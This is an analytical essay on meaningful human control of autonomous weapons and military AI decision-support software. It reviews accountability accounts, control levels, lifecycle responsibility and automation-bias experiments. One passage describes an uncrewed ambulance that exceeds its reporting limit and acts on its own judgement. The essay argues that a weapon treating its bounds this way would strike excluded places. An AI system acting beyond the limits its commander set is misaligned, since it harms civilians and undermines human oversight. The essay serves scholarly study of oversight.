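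Some writers deny that there is a responsibility gap. Susanne Burri argues that a conscientious commander will deploy an autonomous weapon only where it can recognise conditions sufficient to make killing permissible, and that a commander who deploys it elsewhere is responsible for the result. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, point out that a hierarchy of human decisions precedes every deployment, so a chain of responsibility always exists.

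They are right that people made decisions at every stage of the chain. This is already accepted by those who worry about a gap, who argue that each person may have lacked the knowledge that blame requires. Identifying more decisions in the chain does not show that anyone had that knowledge. Burri's argument is stronger because it treats ignorance as a reason not to deploy, but it does not cover a commander who had good grounds for confidence and was wrong.

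Tracing partly closes the responsibility gap. It implies that an army should not use a weapon unless it can name someone who understands the system and accepts responsibility for it. An army that followed this rule would rarely have nobody to answer for a strike. If an army ignored the rule, however, tracing could not provide someone to answer for the strike afterwards.

Meaningful human control does not guarantee a conviction either. Someone may understand a weapon, take proper care and still see it kill civilians. That person owes an explanation, but a court would find neither intent nor knowledge. Roff and Moyes discuss the suggestion that a commander could at most be reckless, and note that international law has no framework for prosecuting individuals for recklessness during hostilities. States would have to change the law to close that part of the accountability gap. It may not always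 need closing, since people also die in accidents with ordinary artillery for which nobody deserves prison.

Divided knowledge is a harder problem. If an engineer knows how the weapon fails, a commander knows the valley where it will be used, and neither knows both, adding more people to the chain does not satisfy the tracing condition. An army might try to solve this by declaring the commander responsible, but that would put her in what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, where she takes the blame for failures she had limited control over. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that legal responsibility without the corresponding control would be hard to enforce in court.

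### Three roles for the human

Amoroso and Tamburrini identify three roles that a human is needed for, and derive the amount of control from them. The human is a fail-safe who prevents a malfunction from becoming an attack on civilians. The human bears accountability, so that a court can punish someone for a crime. The human is also a moral agent, so that a person rather than an artefact makes the decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property.

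The case for keeping a human as a fail-safe is that machines make some mistakes a person would easily avoid. Testers have fooled image-recognition software into taking school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles. So even if a weapon's average record were better than a soldier's, a human could still catch some of its errors. This argument supports adding a person where that person has time to look, but it doesn't show that an approver improves the overall record.

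The third role protects combatants as well as civilians. Robert Sparrow, whom Amoroso and Tamburrini follow here, argues that when an autonomous weapon attacks, nobody decides whether this target should live or die, and that this absence is disrespectful. Burri answers that a robot running its program is no more inconsiderate than a lion hunting its prey. Amoroso and Tamburrini reply that she reduces the decision to kill to a check on whether the target is legitimate. Someone may still decide to spare an enemy soldier who is a lawful target.

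How much control the roles require varies with the weapon and the place. Amoroso and Tamburrini adapt a scale from Noel Sharkey:

| Level | What the program does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing in target selection | Selects the target and starts the attack |
| 2 | Suggests alternative targets | Chooses which to attack |
| 3 | Selects targets | Must approve them before the attack |
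| 4 | Selects and engages targets | Supervises and can abort |
| 5 | Selects and engages targets | Nothing after activation |

Every weapon has to operate at level 1 or 2 unless states have agreed on an exception. Each exception is an if-then rule about the mission, its location and how the weapon works. For instance, level 4 is enough for a weapon that only defends against objects such as rockets and operates in a sufficiently structured setting, which would cover Israel's Iron Dome. Level 3 could suffice for targets that planners chose in advance, when the operator only has to confirm that nothing has changed. It could also suffice against people in places without civilians, such as the high seas, because the person approving the attack can still see whether someone is wounded or surrendering. Loitering, swarming and learned behaviour make a weapon less predictable and move the requirement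 back towards levels 1 and 2.

They consider level 5 incompatible with meaningful control unless the limits in space and time are tight enough that targeting decisions can still be traced to a person. The naval commander's limits of 20 square kilometres and 30 minutes might be tight enough, but Israel's Harpy NG would not meet this condition because it can search for enemy radars for up to nine hours.

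Under the default, even an autonomous weapon that turned out to harm fewer civilians than the alternatives would remain forbidden until states agreed otherwise, and any government could hold up the agreement. Amoroso and Tamburrini defend the default as prudent, given how little anyone knows about how such weapons behave in a confused battle. They add that rules each state makes for itself may differ between countries and change over time. Their argument is a good reason to put the burden of proof on those who want less control, but it does not show that the default would save lives.

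Under Amoroso and Tamburrini's levels, as under the loop terms, an operator's control can be merely nominal. They therefore also require that weapons give operators understandable information and explain proposed targets, and that operators be trained in the weapon's limits. Even with all of this, an operator could face too many decisions in an hour.

### Control without supervision

Wood wants to keep requiring meaningful control, but without requiring supervision. He calls a system "will-extending" if its user understands it well enough to foresee what it will do and uses it to carry out a decision the user has made. The user gains control by limiting what the weapon can do. Hardware sets some of these limits. For example, a drone with one grenade cannot bring down a tall building, and one with a five-mile range cannot reach a city fifty miles away. The user then chooses where and when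 the weapon operates, and finally sets the targeting parameters, such as which sensors must give matching readings before it fires.

Wood's main example is an anti-tank weapon that recognises its targets by radar, engine noise and ground vibration. It can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. Its user can keep it away from farms and building sites, send it at night when farmers are asleep, or add a camera. Wood compares this with a soldier who throws a grenade into a building. The grenade cannot spare anyone, so the soldier must consider beforehand who may be inside. In both cases, the person controls the weapon but does not fully control the outcome, and a mistake may kill civilians.

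Wood assumes that armies act in good faith and excludes weapons that keep learning in the field, whose behaviour the user could not foresee. Within those limits, he makes a strong case that a decision made before releasing a weapon can be a real decision.

Wood's notion of control is weak in another respect, however. He holds that a man who fires blindly into the air has meaningful control over his gun but is using it criminally. Yet he also says that a machine extends a person's will only if that person is competent and can reasonably foresee the results, and the man with the gun cannot tell where the bullets will land. If he nevertheless has meaningful control, requiring such control excludes very little, and nearly all the restrictions must come from the rules on care and distinction. Wood may accept that, since he presents control as a minimum condition and says other legal and moral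 principles could still forbid a weapon.

Wood contrasts such weapons with "will-offloading" systems, to which people hand over their judgement. His standard example is the AI decision support system, even though a person chooses every target it recommends. The system gives its suggestion first, which frames the person's later thinking, and people come to trust the system more than themselves. In his view, someone who simply defers in this way has no control.

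One could object that the officer who sets up a decision support system also chooses its parameters in advance, as the user of an autonomous weapon does. Wood answers that the weapon's user has to think through the whole engagement before release, while an analyst starts thinking only after the recommendation arrives. This difference depends more on how people use the systems than on the kind of system. An analyst can form a view of a building before looking at the software's score, and a commander can release an autonomous weapon into an area that another program recommended. Wood acknowledges that design and training make a large difference to decision support. The distinction is therefore most useful when applied to a particular person on a particular occasion.

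Hepworth and colleagues propose replacing meaningful human control with "meaningful human command". They credit the term to a 2023 paper by Kate Devitt, who modelled it on the directives patients write about their future medical care. Their own version draws on mission command, a practice with roots in the nineteenth-century Prussian army. A commander states the purpose, the desired end state and the limits, and subordinates decide how to get there. Some of those subordinates would be machines, which is a step towards the view that people and machines share agency.

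Their three reasons for the change are that an enemy can jam the radio link that continuous supervision needs, that waiting for a human loses the speed for which armies buy these systems, and that armies already assign responsibility through command. All three are objections to requiring supervision, as Hepworth and colleagues do in their definition of control. These objections have little force against Horowitz and Scharre or Wood, who do not require it.

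The proposal is illustrated by a fictional story about an ambulance. A commander tells an uncrewed vehicle to take a wounded soldier to hospital, to stay hidden, and to report if a detour would add more than 5 per cent to the journey. Dust on the track slows the vehicle, adding 2 to 3 per cent, and it carries on. Then a fallen tree forces a detour of 7 per cent. The vehicle sends a message, which fails, and takes the detour anyway because delay could kill the patient. The commander approves the decision afterwards.

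Most people would want an ambulance to do that, but a weapon that treated the edge of its target area the same way would attack places its commander had excluded. Mission command tolerates initiative in human subordinates partly because they understand the law and can go to prison, neither of which is true of a machine. Hepworth and colleagues respond that designers should build legal and ethical constraints into the machine, testers should certify it for each kind of mission, and humans should train with it extensively. The military unit as a whole would then be accountable. They concede that humans can trust the machine but it cannot trust them, and that nobody has yet measured, formalised or even defined a machine's side of "shared understanding". Until somebody does, a commander has no good way to check that a weapon has interpreted her intent correctly.

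### One strike under six accounts

A hypothetical strike shows how the accounts differ. At two in the morning a commander releases an anti-tank weapon like Wood's to search a square of 3 by 3 kilometres for two hours and destroy any armoured vehicle. She has read in the manual that it cannot distinguish tanks from bulldozers, so she has chosen to use it at night. A drone survey six hours before the release found no civilian vehicles. At one o'clock shelling brought down a house in the square, but the report has not reached her. Neighbours fetch a bulldozer to dig out the family. At ten past three the weapon, to which nobody has a link, destroys the bulldozer and kills three people.

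The strike fails the tracking condition because neither the weapon nor anyone connected with it could respond to the rescue, which was an overwhelming reason to hold fire. The weapon would have behaved the same way if the bulldozer had been a tank. The strike meets the tracing condition because the commander knew the weapon's weakness and knew that the decision was hers. So on Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, the strike was not under meaningful human control, but the commander still has to answer for it. The remaining verdicts in the table come from applying each account's conditions to the same facts.

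| Account | Was there meaningful control? | Where the failure lies |
|---|---|---|
| Roff and Moyes | No | The survey was out of date, and nothing made timely intervention possible |
| Horowitz and Scharre | Only if a six-hour-old survey was sufficient | The information, or nowhere |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | No | Tracking |
| Amoroso and Tamburrini | No | No fail-safe, and nobody decided to attack this vehicle |
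| Wood | Yes | The care with which she chose the place and hours, if anywhere |
| Hepworth and colleagues | Depends on the bounds she set and the weapon's certification | The limits in the order, or the testing behind them |

Now suppose that the testers had discovered the problem with bulldozers and left it out of the manual. The engineers knew about the weakness but not that the weapon would go near a village, while the commander knew about the village but not the weakness. Tracing fails as well, unless one of them understood enough of both. Wood's verdict also changes, because the commander could no longer foresee what the weapon might do. Horowitz and Scharre's verdict would change too, because she lacked information about the weapon, regardless of the survey's age. The accounts largely agree about hidden defects but differ over risks that a commander knows about and accepts. There would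 be a true responsibility gap only if honest and thorough testing had failed to reveal the weakness at all.

### Different verdicts on the same weapon

The British Brimstone missile can search for targets inside a "kill box" that its operator has drawn. It does not loiter, so the operator has to be fairly sure that the box contains targets or risk wasting the missile. Amoroso and Tamburrini call it a borderline case and decide against it because the missile, rather than the operator, picks the vehicle. On Wood's account, it extends the operator's will, provided the operator knows its limits and has drawn the box with care. It would also satisfy Horowitz and Scharre's components if the information about the box was good. Roff and Moyes would first have to settle whether everything in the box belongs to one attack. Hepworth and colleagues' account has little bearing on it, since a commander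 has nothing to delegate to a missile that cannot interpret intent.

An earlier version of the Brimstone missile worked only in autonomous mode, which Britain's rules of engagement in Afghanistan did not allow, so the Royal Air Force asked for a laser-guided version that let a person select the target. Amoroso and Tamburrini take this as evidence that even the users of such weapons have doubts about them. But it concerns only one campaign, and rules of engagement can be stricter than the law.

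The disagreement over the Harpy NG is partly about words. Amoroso and Tamburrini say that a nine-hour search leaves the commander without meaningful control. Wood, who insists that responsible use needs narrow limits of place and time, could accept that the commander controls the weapon but condemn the same mission as reckless. The difference would matter in a treaty, because a rule about control could forbid using the weapon this way in advance, whereas a rule about reckless use would leave the judgement to each commander.

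The accounts diverge most over software that suggests targets but does not fire. A program that offers an officer several targets and waits for a choice is at level 2, so it meets Amoroso and Tamburrini's default without needing an exception from states, provided its design and the officer's training are adequate. Wood sees the same program as the typical case of people handing over their will. Which account is right about a particular program depends on whether the officers who use it still reject the targets they should.

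## From control to agency shared between humans and machines

An officer can lose the habit of rejecting bad targets while keeping full authority to reject them. Suppose she reads the software's list first every morning, and it has been right for three months. She will probably begin to ask which of the listed buildings to strike, when she might once have asked whether anything in the town was worth striking. Accounts of meaningful control mostly describe what people do to machines, but here the machine influences the person. Ingvild Bode, a professor of international relations in Denmark, thinks this influence matters enough to replace control with agency as the central concept.

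### Why move from control to agency

In much of the debate, according to Bode, control is something an individual exerts over a system, mainly when using force. That view suits a machine that has taken over a physical job, such as flying to a point on a map. With an AI DSS, people hand over part of the thinking too, and as Wood noted, the software's suggestion frames what they think next. An officer who sees eleven buildings marked as suspicious will compare them with each other and may never consider a twelfth. In its *Submission pursuant to A/RES/79/239* to the UN, Bode's research group AutoNorms likewise warns that systems recommending actions narrow the options people choose from. In *The Life Cycle of AI in the Military Domain (Part 2)*, notes for a UN meeting in Geneva, Bode (2026) calls this a "two-sided relationship".

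Timing is another reason to move from control to agency. *Ensuring the exercise of human agency in AI-based military systems* (Bode, Nadibaidze and colleagues, 2025) lists twelve technical, ethical, legal and strategic concerns that arise at different stages of a system's life. It concludes that efforts to secure a high quality of human agency cannot be limited to the final stage of targeting. The Asser Institute's *DILEMA Statement on the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military*, from a separate research project, also prefers agency. It credits meaningful human control with framing the early debate on autonomous weapons, but finds the concept too simple for situations in which people and systems depend on each other.

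Roff and Moyes require that the user have accurate information, and Horowitz and Scharre require training, so neither account of control assumes that a person learns nothing from the machine they command. But both mostly leave out that the information may come from the same machine the person has to control, and that months of use may change how the person reads it. An operator could meet every condition in the first week and fail several by the twelfth, even if the weapon, the rules and the screen stayed the same, so a single inspection at the start would miss the problem.

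Bode has also kept the concept of control. In January 2025 she wrote about a shift in terminology from human control to human agency, but by June 2026 she was presenting agency to diplomats as an "under-recognized dimension of human judgment and control". The later version is easier to defend because it treats agency as something a person needs in order to have control, and it lets states keep the term they have spent a decade negotiating over.

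### What counts as having agency

The three-part definition of human agency comes from the AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026), a toolkit that Bode's team wrote with 49 practitioners and researchers. The parts are easier to discuss with short names:

- Understanding: the person can "understand and reasonably foresee a system's functions and effects in a relevant context".
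- Deliberation: the person can "deliberate and decide upon suitable actions in a timely manner".
- Action: the person can "act in a way that can impact the use of the system".

An analyst may know that her recognition software did well in trials, but not that its developers trained it on images from a region her unit has since left. She knows what the software does in general but cannot foresee what it will do here, so she lacks understanding. She would also lack it if she could not tell when it would be wrong to act on a correct output. For example, the software might correctly identify a lorry as military when it is carrying prisoners.

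Deliberation can fail because there is too little time, as may happen to a C-RAM operator. It can also fail when there are hours available, if the screen offers only one course of action and a button to accept it, or if the officer is too tired to think of another. It also fails when a legal adviser reaches the right answer an hour after the strike.

Action fails when a person's decision changes nothing. Suppose an officer refuses a target, but it goes back into the queue and appears an hour later on a colleague's screen with no note of the refusal. The first officer understood the case and thought it through, but the refusal did not affect whether the strike went ahead. Like the clerk at the vehicle registration office, this officer has time and information but no power over the outcome. The usual description of nominal control omits this lack of power.

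A person needs all three capacities at once. AutoNorms described the third as acting "in a way where responsibility is guaranteed", but the wording has since changed. Under the earlier wording, nobody could say whether an officer had agency without first deciding who was responsible, yet a court would have to examine the officer's agency, among other things, to decide that. An inspector can check whether the newer wording is met by having an officer refuse a target and tracking what happens next.

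The definition sets no thresholds for what is reasonable, suitable or timely, and it leaves out the person's purpose. A commander who understands the software perfectly, thinks carefully and uses it to bomb a crowded market has all three capacities. The AutoPractices Project handles this by assuming that people act on the principle of humanity that underlies IHL, and it states that its practices do not replace legal duties. More human agency therefore enables lawful conduct but does not make it likely, and it would help an army with bad intentions carry them out more competently.

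### Distributed agency and the spectrum

Everything so far concerns what people can do. Bode takes a bolder idea, distributed agency, from science and technology studies, which examines how technical and social arrangements shape each other. Actor-network theory, one school within that field, uses "actant" for "whoever or whatever takes part in the process". A speed bump is an actant because drivers slow down for it much as they would for a police officer. The theory locates agency in the relations between participants and in what they do together, rather than in the driver or the bump.

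If agency in targeting is shared, neither "the officer chose the building" nor "the software chose the building" describes the decision well. The software gave the building a score. The officer read the score as a sign of danger because the previous six high scores had turned out to be rocket stores, and she looked at that street because the map had centred there. Each would have acted differently without the other.

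Bode recognises typical differences between people and AI systems. People have common sense and judge by context, and they tend to attribute intentions to machines. AI systems focus on details over the big picture, lack an understanding of the world, and cannot reliably answer "I don't know". But she warns against treating the machine's contribution as independent of people, because people chose the machine's design and labelled its data.

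Forms of distributed agency lie along a spectrum, from practices in which humans keep most of the room for choice to practices in which the machine has most of it. Her diagram marks five illustrative practices, P1 to P5, along this spectrum. Armies are supposed to place their own practices on it, track how they move over time, and decide whether they like the direction. She expects several pressures to push practices towards the machine end: automation bias, too much data, too little time, and the ambition to fight at machine speed.

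The diagram is in some tension with actor-network theory. The theory holds that agency exists only in relations, but the diagram puts "human agency" at one end of a line and "machine agency" at the other, as though each were a separate quantity. The diagram makes better sense as a record of how much a person could still change in a given practice. Read this way, it does not depend on the theory, so readers who find the theory obscure can still use it.

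The spectrum is also harder to apply to a headquarters than to one person at a desk. Several systems may feed data to one another, and people may act on one system's output without seeing the other systems. AutoNorms points out that the staff as a whole may then exercise little agency, even though its members make many decisions.

### The trouble with lists of strengths

Armed forces tend to describe the same arrangements more optimistically. A 2018 British Ministry of Defence concept note, which Bode quotes, divides tasks by what humans and machines each do best, and a US Army official promised formations "more capable than the sum" of their human and robotic parts. This is the reasoning behind the MABA-MABA trap, and lists of what humans and machines each do best have influenced engineers since at least the 1970s.

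Dekker and Woods, whose 2002 critique Bode draws on, objected that such lists presume "fixed human and machine strengths and weaknesses". Dividing the work changes what people are good at. For example, a sailor who has plotted ships by hand for ten years can tell when a contact looks odd. The navy might give the plotting to software, which is faster, and ask the sailor to watch for odd contacts, which humans are better at spotting. But people are poor at watching a screen on which almost nothing happens, and the sailor would no longer get the practice that made odd contacts stand out. After two years, the sailor would have largely lost this skill, even though it would still be listed as a human strength.

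Lists of what people and machines each do better can still be useful, since software is better at searching a million images. But the critique shows that such a list describes people and machines before they work together, so an army has to test how they perform together, and test again after long use.

*Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023) proposes a different division of work, in which humans can make all the moral decisions and machines make none. An advantage of this rule is that it still applies when machines improve, because even a better machine is not entitled to make moral decisions. But it is hard to say which decisions are moral. Approving a strike obviously is one. Setting the minimum number of pixels a shape needs before the software classifies it as a person may also be one, even though it seems like an engineering choice, because too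 high a minimum could make the software miss children.

### Fitting the division to the task

Bode suggests that when armies use an AI DSS, a tilt in agency towards the machine may be less of a problem in processing data than in nominating targets, though this will depend on the context. The AutoPractices Project makes this a rule for designers, who should provide for more human intervention when the risk is higher. Intervention can mean cross-checking outputs, limiting the overall speed of decisions, or being able to override the system or switch it off. This is a sensible way to allocate scarce attention, because analysts who had to examine every frame of video themselves would have no time left to examine the buildings that someone might bomb.

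In the following invented workflow, a brigade looking for an enemy headquarters in a town receives 10,000 short video clips a day. The positions depend on who set the options and how easily a person could change the result.

| Task | Place on the spectrum | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting the clips and discarding 9,800 | Near the machine end | Nobody watches the discarded clips |
| Combining clips, intercepts and reports on one map | Machine side | Analysts can open the sources behind a symbol, but cannot see a link that the software missed |
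| Setting the rule for a suspicious building | Human side | An officer picks the signs and the threshold, using the software's past results |
| Nominating and ranking twelve buildings | Machine side, near the middle | The software makes the list; an officer wrote the rule and can add a building |
| Checking a nominated building | Human side if analysts start from other sources, machine side if they start from the software's file | The starting point affects what they look for |
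| Estimating civilian casualties | Middle | The software calculates the figure; a planner can dispute the number of residents it assumes |
| Recommending a weapon and a time | Middle | The software offers three options; a planner can construct a fourth |
| Judging whether the expected harm is excessive, and approving | Near the human end | The commander weighs unlike things and can refuse |

The software does the nomination, which would worry Bode. The brigade could shift nomination to people by having an analyst write a shortlist before opening the software's, and then discussing the differences. This would take perhaps an hour a day, whereas sorting the clips by hand would take dozens of people.

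The bottom row is less reassuring than it looks. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, a post by the AI auditing firm BABL AI, argues that when language-model agents combine the data, the system makes the decisions that matter before an operator sees a possible target. In the example, the commander weighs the military value of a building against a casualty figure. If the only clips of children going in were among the 9,800, the figure and the commander's judgement are both soundly reasoned but don't take the children into account.

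Data processing can therefore be as dangerous as nomination. The danger depends largely on whether someone later in the process could notice the mistake. Suppose an analyst watches 200 of the discarded clips, picked at random. If 98 of all the discarded clips show children at the building, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is about 87 per cent. If only five do, it is about 10 per cent. Sampling makes heavy reliance on the machine tolerable for common errors but does little about rare ones. The brigade would have to look for those in another way, such as by retrieving every clip of a building once the software has nominated it.

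### Who acts at each stage of the lifecycle

People who will never see the town make many of the choices in the workflow. In 2024, a research group of the IEEE Standards Association, part of the international engineers' organisation, published a model that divides a military AI system's lifecycle into nine stages. Conn and Bode (2025), who helped write the model, explain it in *Establishing human responsibility and accountability at early stages of the lifecycle*, and the AutoPractices Project describes who acts at these stages. The choices in the right-hand column are examples.

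| Stage | People who mainly act | A choice that affects later users |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Before development | Politicians, military leaders, manufacturers | What the system is for, and where nobody may use it |
| 2. Research and development | Designers, researchers, developers | Which data to train it on and what the screen shows |
| 3. Procurement and acquisition | Officials who buy equipment | Whether to believe the vendor's figures |
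| 4. Testing, evaluation, verification and validation | Engineers and computer scientists, with lawyers, ethicists and operators | Whether it is ready, including whether users understand it |
| 5. Education, training and human-system integration | Training officials and instructors | How much practice users get in challenging outputs |
| 6. Political and strategic considerations | Political leaders | Whether to use it in this conflict, given the risk of escalation |
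| 7. Operational-level command and control | Commanders and their staffs | The area, period and types of target |
| 8. Tactical employment | Operators and unit commanders | Whether to act on this output now |
| 9. Review, reuse or retirement | Reviewers who report to leaders and developers | Whether to keep, change or withdraw it |

The case of the analyst whose software was trained on only one region shows how the stages connect. The developers could have recorded this limit in stage 2, and the buyers could have asked for the record in stage 3. Testers could have tried the software on images from the new region, instructors could have warned about the limit, and the commander could have kept the system out of the area. The analyst, in stage 8, has almost no way to discover the problem herself. Her lack of understanding results from what five other groups did or failed to do, so a rule about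 her conduct alone would not fix it.

Although the model numbers its stages, they overlap, and a software update in the middle of a campaign returns a system to testing while units are still using it. The model therefore adds five activities that continue throughout: legal, ethical and policy evaluation; transfers of responsibility, accountability and knowledge; attention to the human users; testing and maintenance; and risk assessment. Opinio Juris' *Bridging Understandings of the Military AI Lifecycle* (2026) goes further and describes the whole process as recursive, because questions of accountability, bias and judgement come up in every phase.

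Conn and Bode argue that investigators should also look for responsible humans in the stages before an AI-enabled system is used, because people have clearer control over it then than during use, when it is most autonomous. To assess the operator's responsibility, they ask whether the operator had enough training on the interface, received data in a form and at a speed they could keep up with, and understood the system's limits. If not, it may be unreasonable to hold the operator or even the commander accountable, and the responsibility may lie with people at an earlier stage. Conn and Bode accept that states may have to change the law to hold those people accountable.

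The model supports the view that people can exercise control beforehand, since it shows how much "beforehand" includes. The objection that a designer cannot call off an attack still stands, but the model shows how much the person who can call it off depends on the other eight stages.

### Objections to sharing agency with machines

Many philosophers would object that a machine cannot share agency because it has none. A landslide can destroy a village, but it has no purpose, so it does not act in the way a person does. Bode's own Geneva definition seems to support this objection, because it describes agency as an "intentional capacity". Conn and Bode advise speakers to avoid implying that an AI system "simply has agency", and to name the human decisions behind an outcome.

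One reply is that "actant" was never meant to imply purpose. The term covers anything that makes a difference, including the speed bump, which has no intentions. This reply defends the theory by weakening its claim. If machine agency means only that the machine affects what people see and do, "influence" would be a clearer word and would not tempt anyone to blame the software. The objection is therefore right about the vocabulary, but the officer with the list still decides differently from the officer without it, and most of Bode's recommendations depend only on that observation.

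A more practical worry is that sharing agency with machines will also spread the blame, so that each person bears less of it. AutoNorms itself warns that people who decide together with a system may feel less morally responsible for the result. Lawyers have a further concern because courts need a human defendant and already face the responsibility gap.

But several people can each be fully responsible for the same harm. If two guards with keys to an armoury both leave it open, each is fully to blame for the theft that follows. Similarly, a developer who hid a defect and an officer who ignored a warning can both be responsible for a strike, and the software's influence reduces neither person's responsibility. Treating agency as distributed can make blame fairer, because it directs attention to whoever arranged the work so badly that an operator became a moral crumple zone. It also lets every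 operator offer the excuse that the machine shaped her judgement. That excuse should count if she had no way to check the machine's output, but not if she could have checked it and didn't.

*Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* describes a proposal by Yazdanpanah and colleagues to define responsibility, blame, accountability and liability formally enough for a computer to process, while allowing several agents to share control. This could help an investigator work through a good record of who knew what, though it could not supply knowledge that nobody had.

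The spectrum has no unit of measurement, which is a serious weakness in a tool meant for mapping. One officer could place a practice at P2 and another could place it at P4, and no observation would show which of them was right. Bode's proposal to track movement over time partly avoids this problem, because people who disagree about where a practice lies may still agree that it has moved, though only when the movement is large.

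Some aspects of a practice can be measured. An army could give two similar groups of officers the same 100 files, one group with the software's recommendations and one without. If the officers without recommendations approve 60 and the others approve 85, the recommendations have produced a net shift of 25 approvals. This measures influence but not harm, since the 25 extra targets may all have been lawful and important. The Pentagon has also adopted a nine-point scale of Human Readiness Levels, which Conn and Bode recommend. It rates a technology's readiness for human use by how far developers have completed the relevant evaluations. Tired staff could still be led to agree with the recommendations of a system that scores nine.

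Finally, the word "team" may encourage people to trust software more than they should, since they already tend to attribute intentions to machines. Members of a team have a common aim, can let each other down and, in war, share the danger. A program does none of this. Engineers can reply that the word helps them remember to build systems that show what they are doing and hand over tasks in good time, but they could build such systems without it. Bode wants armies to acknowledge that human-machine teaming creates a new entity, with properties that neither part had alone. That claim is compatible with calling the machine a tool, because tools can also affect their users' judgement, as a bad map can ruin a commander's.

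### Whether machine-paced killing wears down moral judgement

Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz, two scholars of the ethics of war, see a more fundamental harm than people lacking the means to decide well. According to Bode, they argued in 2023 that killing with AI becomes systematic and routine and dehumanises its targets. They argue that this reduces or even destroys moral agency, the capacity to judge right and wrong and to remain responsible for one's choices.

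An officer's working day illustrates the argument. Software turns people into entries with scores, and a new entry arrives as soon as she has dealt with the last. Approving is the quickest response, and she needs no reason to do it. If she stops to ask whether this man should die, she holds up the queue and has to justify the delay. After some weeks the question no longer occurs to her. She could still pass every test of understanding, deliberation and action, because she has kept those capacities and only stopped using them for moral questions. If Renic and Schwarz are right, the work undermines the toolkit's assumption that people act on the principle of humanity.

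Bode adds that the effect may spread. Without regulation, what one unit does under pressure becomes normal practice, and later units learn it as the proper way to work.

Armies, however, killed systematically long before they had AI. Bomber crews in the Second World War attacked cities from lists, and American commanders in Vietnam judged progress by body counts. So the cause may be quotas, distance and bureaucracy, which all predate the software. Renic and Schwarz could answer that software removes the practical limit on all three, since clerks can produce only so many names. That is plausible, but it means AI accelerates an old problem, and a commander could then limit the pace without giving up the software.

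Dispassion is not always bad for civilians. Soldiers have committed many massacres out of fear, rage or revenge, and an officer who follows a procedure at a desk may be less likely to take part in one. But the procedure may exclude mercy along with rage. A soldier who sees an enemy bathing in a river may decide not to shoot, even though the law allows it, whereas an officer who sees only an entry on a list has no such prompt for mercy. Which effect is larger probably depends on whether the army is disciplined or vengeful.

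As Bode reports it, the claim is that the people attacked also lose some of their moral agency. This is hard to accept literally, because a woman whose street is on a target list can judge right and wrong as well as she could the day before. The claim is more convincing as a version of Sparrow's complaint about disrespect, which would stand even if the work did not harm the killers' own judgement.

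The claim about the killers is that their thinking changes over months, and argument and historical comparison can show only that such a change is possible. An army could learn more by limiting its staff to, for example, ten target nominations a day while keeping the same scores and screens. If officers then began to question targets again, the pace was the main cause. If they still approved whatever appeared, the problem would be the presentation of people as scored entries, which slowing the queue would not fix.

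## What experiments find about people who decide with a machine

Most experiments on people who decide with a machine last only minutes. A volunteer looks at an image for a few seconds, says what it shows, receives a recommendation and answers again. The researchers know the right answer and can make the recommendation wrong on purpose, so they can count how often it leads volunteers to switch from a right answer to a wrong one. In a war nobody can count this reliably, because the truth about a target may come out years later or never.

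### Following wrong advice

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from its wing taper, wing tips and tail whether a partly hidden plane was their own side's or the enemy's. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either thoroughly tested or still in testing, and decided at random whether its advice was right.

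In the version of their study published in 2024, Horowitz and Kahn report that people with the least experience of AI were slightly prone to algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine's advice even when it is good. Automation bias appeared among people who knew a little about AI and levelled off among those who knew most.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports on 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point who took the test in May 2025. It compares them with 702 of the original participants who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the algorithm's advice by eye, the public group followed wrong advice in 9.0 per cent of rounds and the cadets in 3.9 per cent, counting rounds in which the advice was right. A statistical model estimates that when the advice was wrong, the public group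 followed it in 18.2 per cent of rounds and the cadets in 8.3 per cent. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as thoroughly tested as when it was described as still in testing. The description made almost no difference to the public group.

Kahn and her co-authors think military training is a likely reason, but accept that they cannot prove it because people were not assigned to West Point at random. The cadets got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, compared with 52 per cent for the public, which is barely better than guessing. The public also took the test in 2022, before AI tools became so familiar. The statistical model adjusts for practice scores, age, sex and knowledge of AI, but not for other differences between the public and people who choose a military academy.

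Their figures for algorithm aversion, about 45 per cent of rounds for the public and 44 per cent for the cadets, are harder to interpret. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, and the adviser was an algorithm in four of the nine conditions, so one would expect about 524 rounds with advice from an algorithm. They count 516, but would have counted about half as many if they had included only rounds in which the advice contradicted the cadet. The aversion figure therefore seems to include cadets who were right, saw the algorithm agree and kept their answer. Kahn and colleagues also acknowledge that some people may have kept their answer when the advice contradicted it because they were confident in their answer, not because they distrusted the machine.

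Advice had a much stronger effect in an experiment by Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. The 135 participants acted as drone operators. Each saw eight images for 650 milliseconds apiece, four with an enemy symbol and four with a civilian one. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say from memory which symbol it had carried. A humanoid robot agreed or disagreed at random, and the participant answered again and then decided whether to fire a missile.

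When the robot disagreed, people reversed their identification in 58.3 per cent of cases and their decision about whether to kill in 61.9 per cent. Their first answers were right 72.1 per cent of the time, but accuracy fell to 53.8 per cent when the robot disagreed. In a second experiment, with robots on a screen, people again reversed most of their decisions. They trusted the most humanlike robot slightly more than the least humanlike.

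The participants kept some of their own judgement. If they had reversed right and wrong answers at the same rate, accuracy would have fallen to about 46 per cent. It stayed higher because they were more likely to reverse a first answer that was wrong.

Deferring to the robot may have been reasonable. Participants who reversed their answers had rated their initial confidence at only 49 out of 100, and the robot had introduced itself as fallible but programmed to process images. Someone who feels close to guessing has a reason to defer to an adviser who seems likely to do better. But participants had no evidence that the robot did better, and they never learned which answers were right. An analyst in the first week with new software may be in much the same position, unlike one who has seen its results for a year. Holbrook and his co-authors say they wanted to create a sense of grave stakes,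 not to reproduce real targeting procedures.

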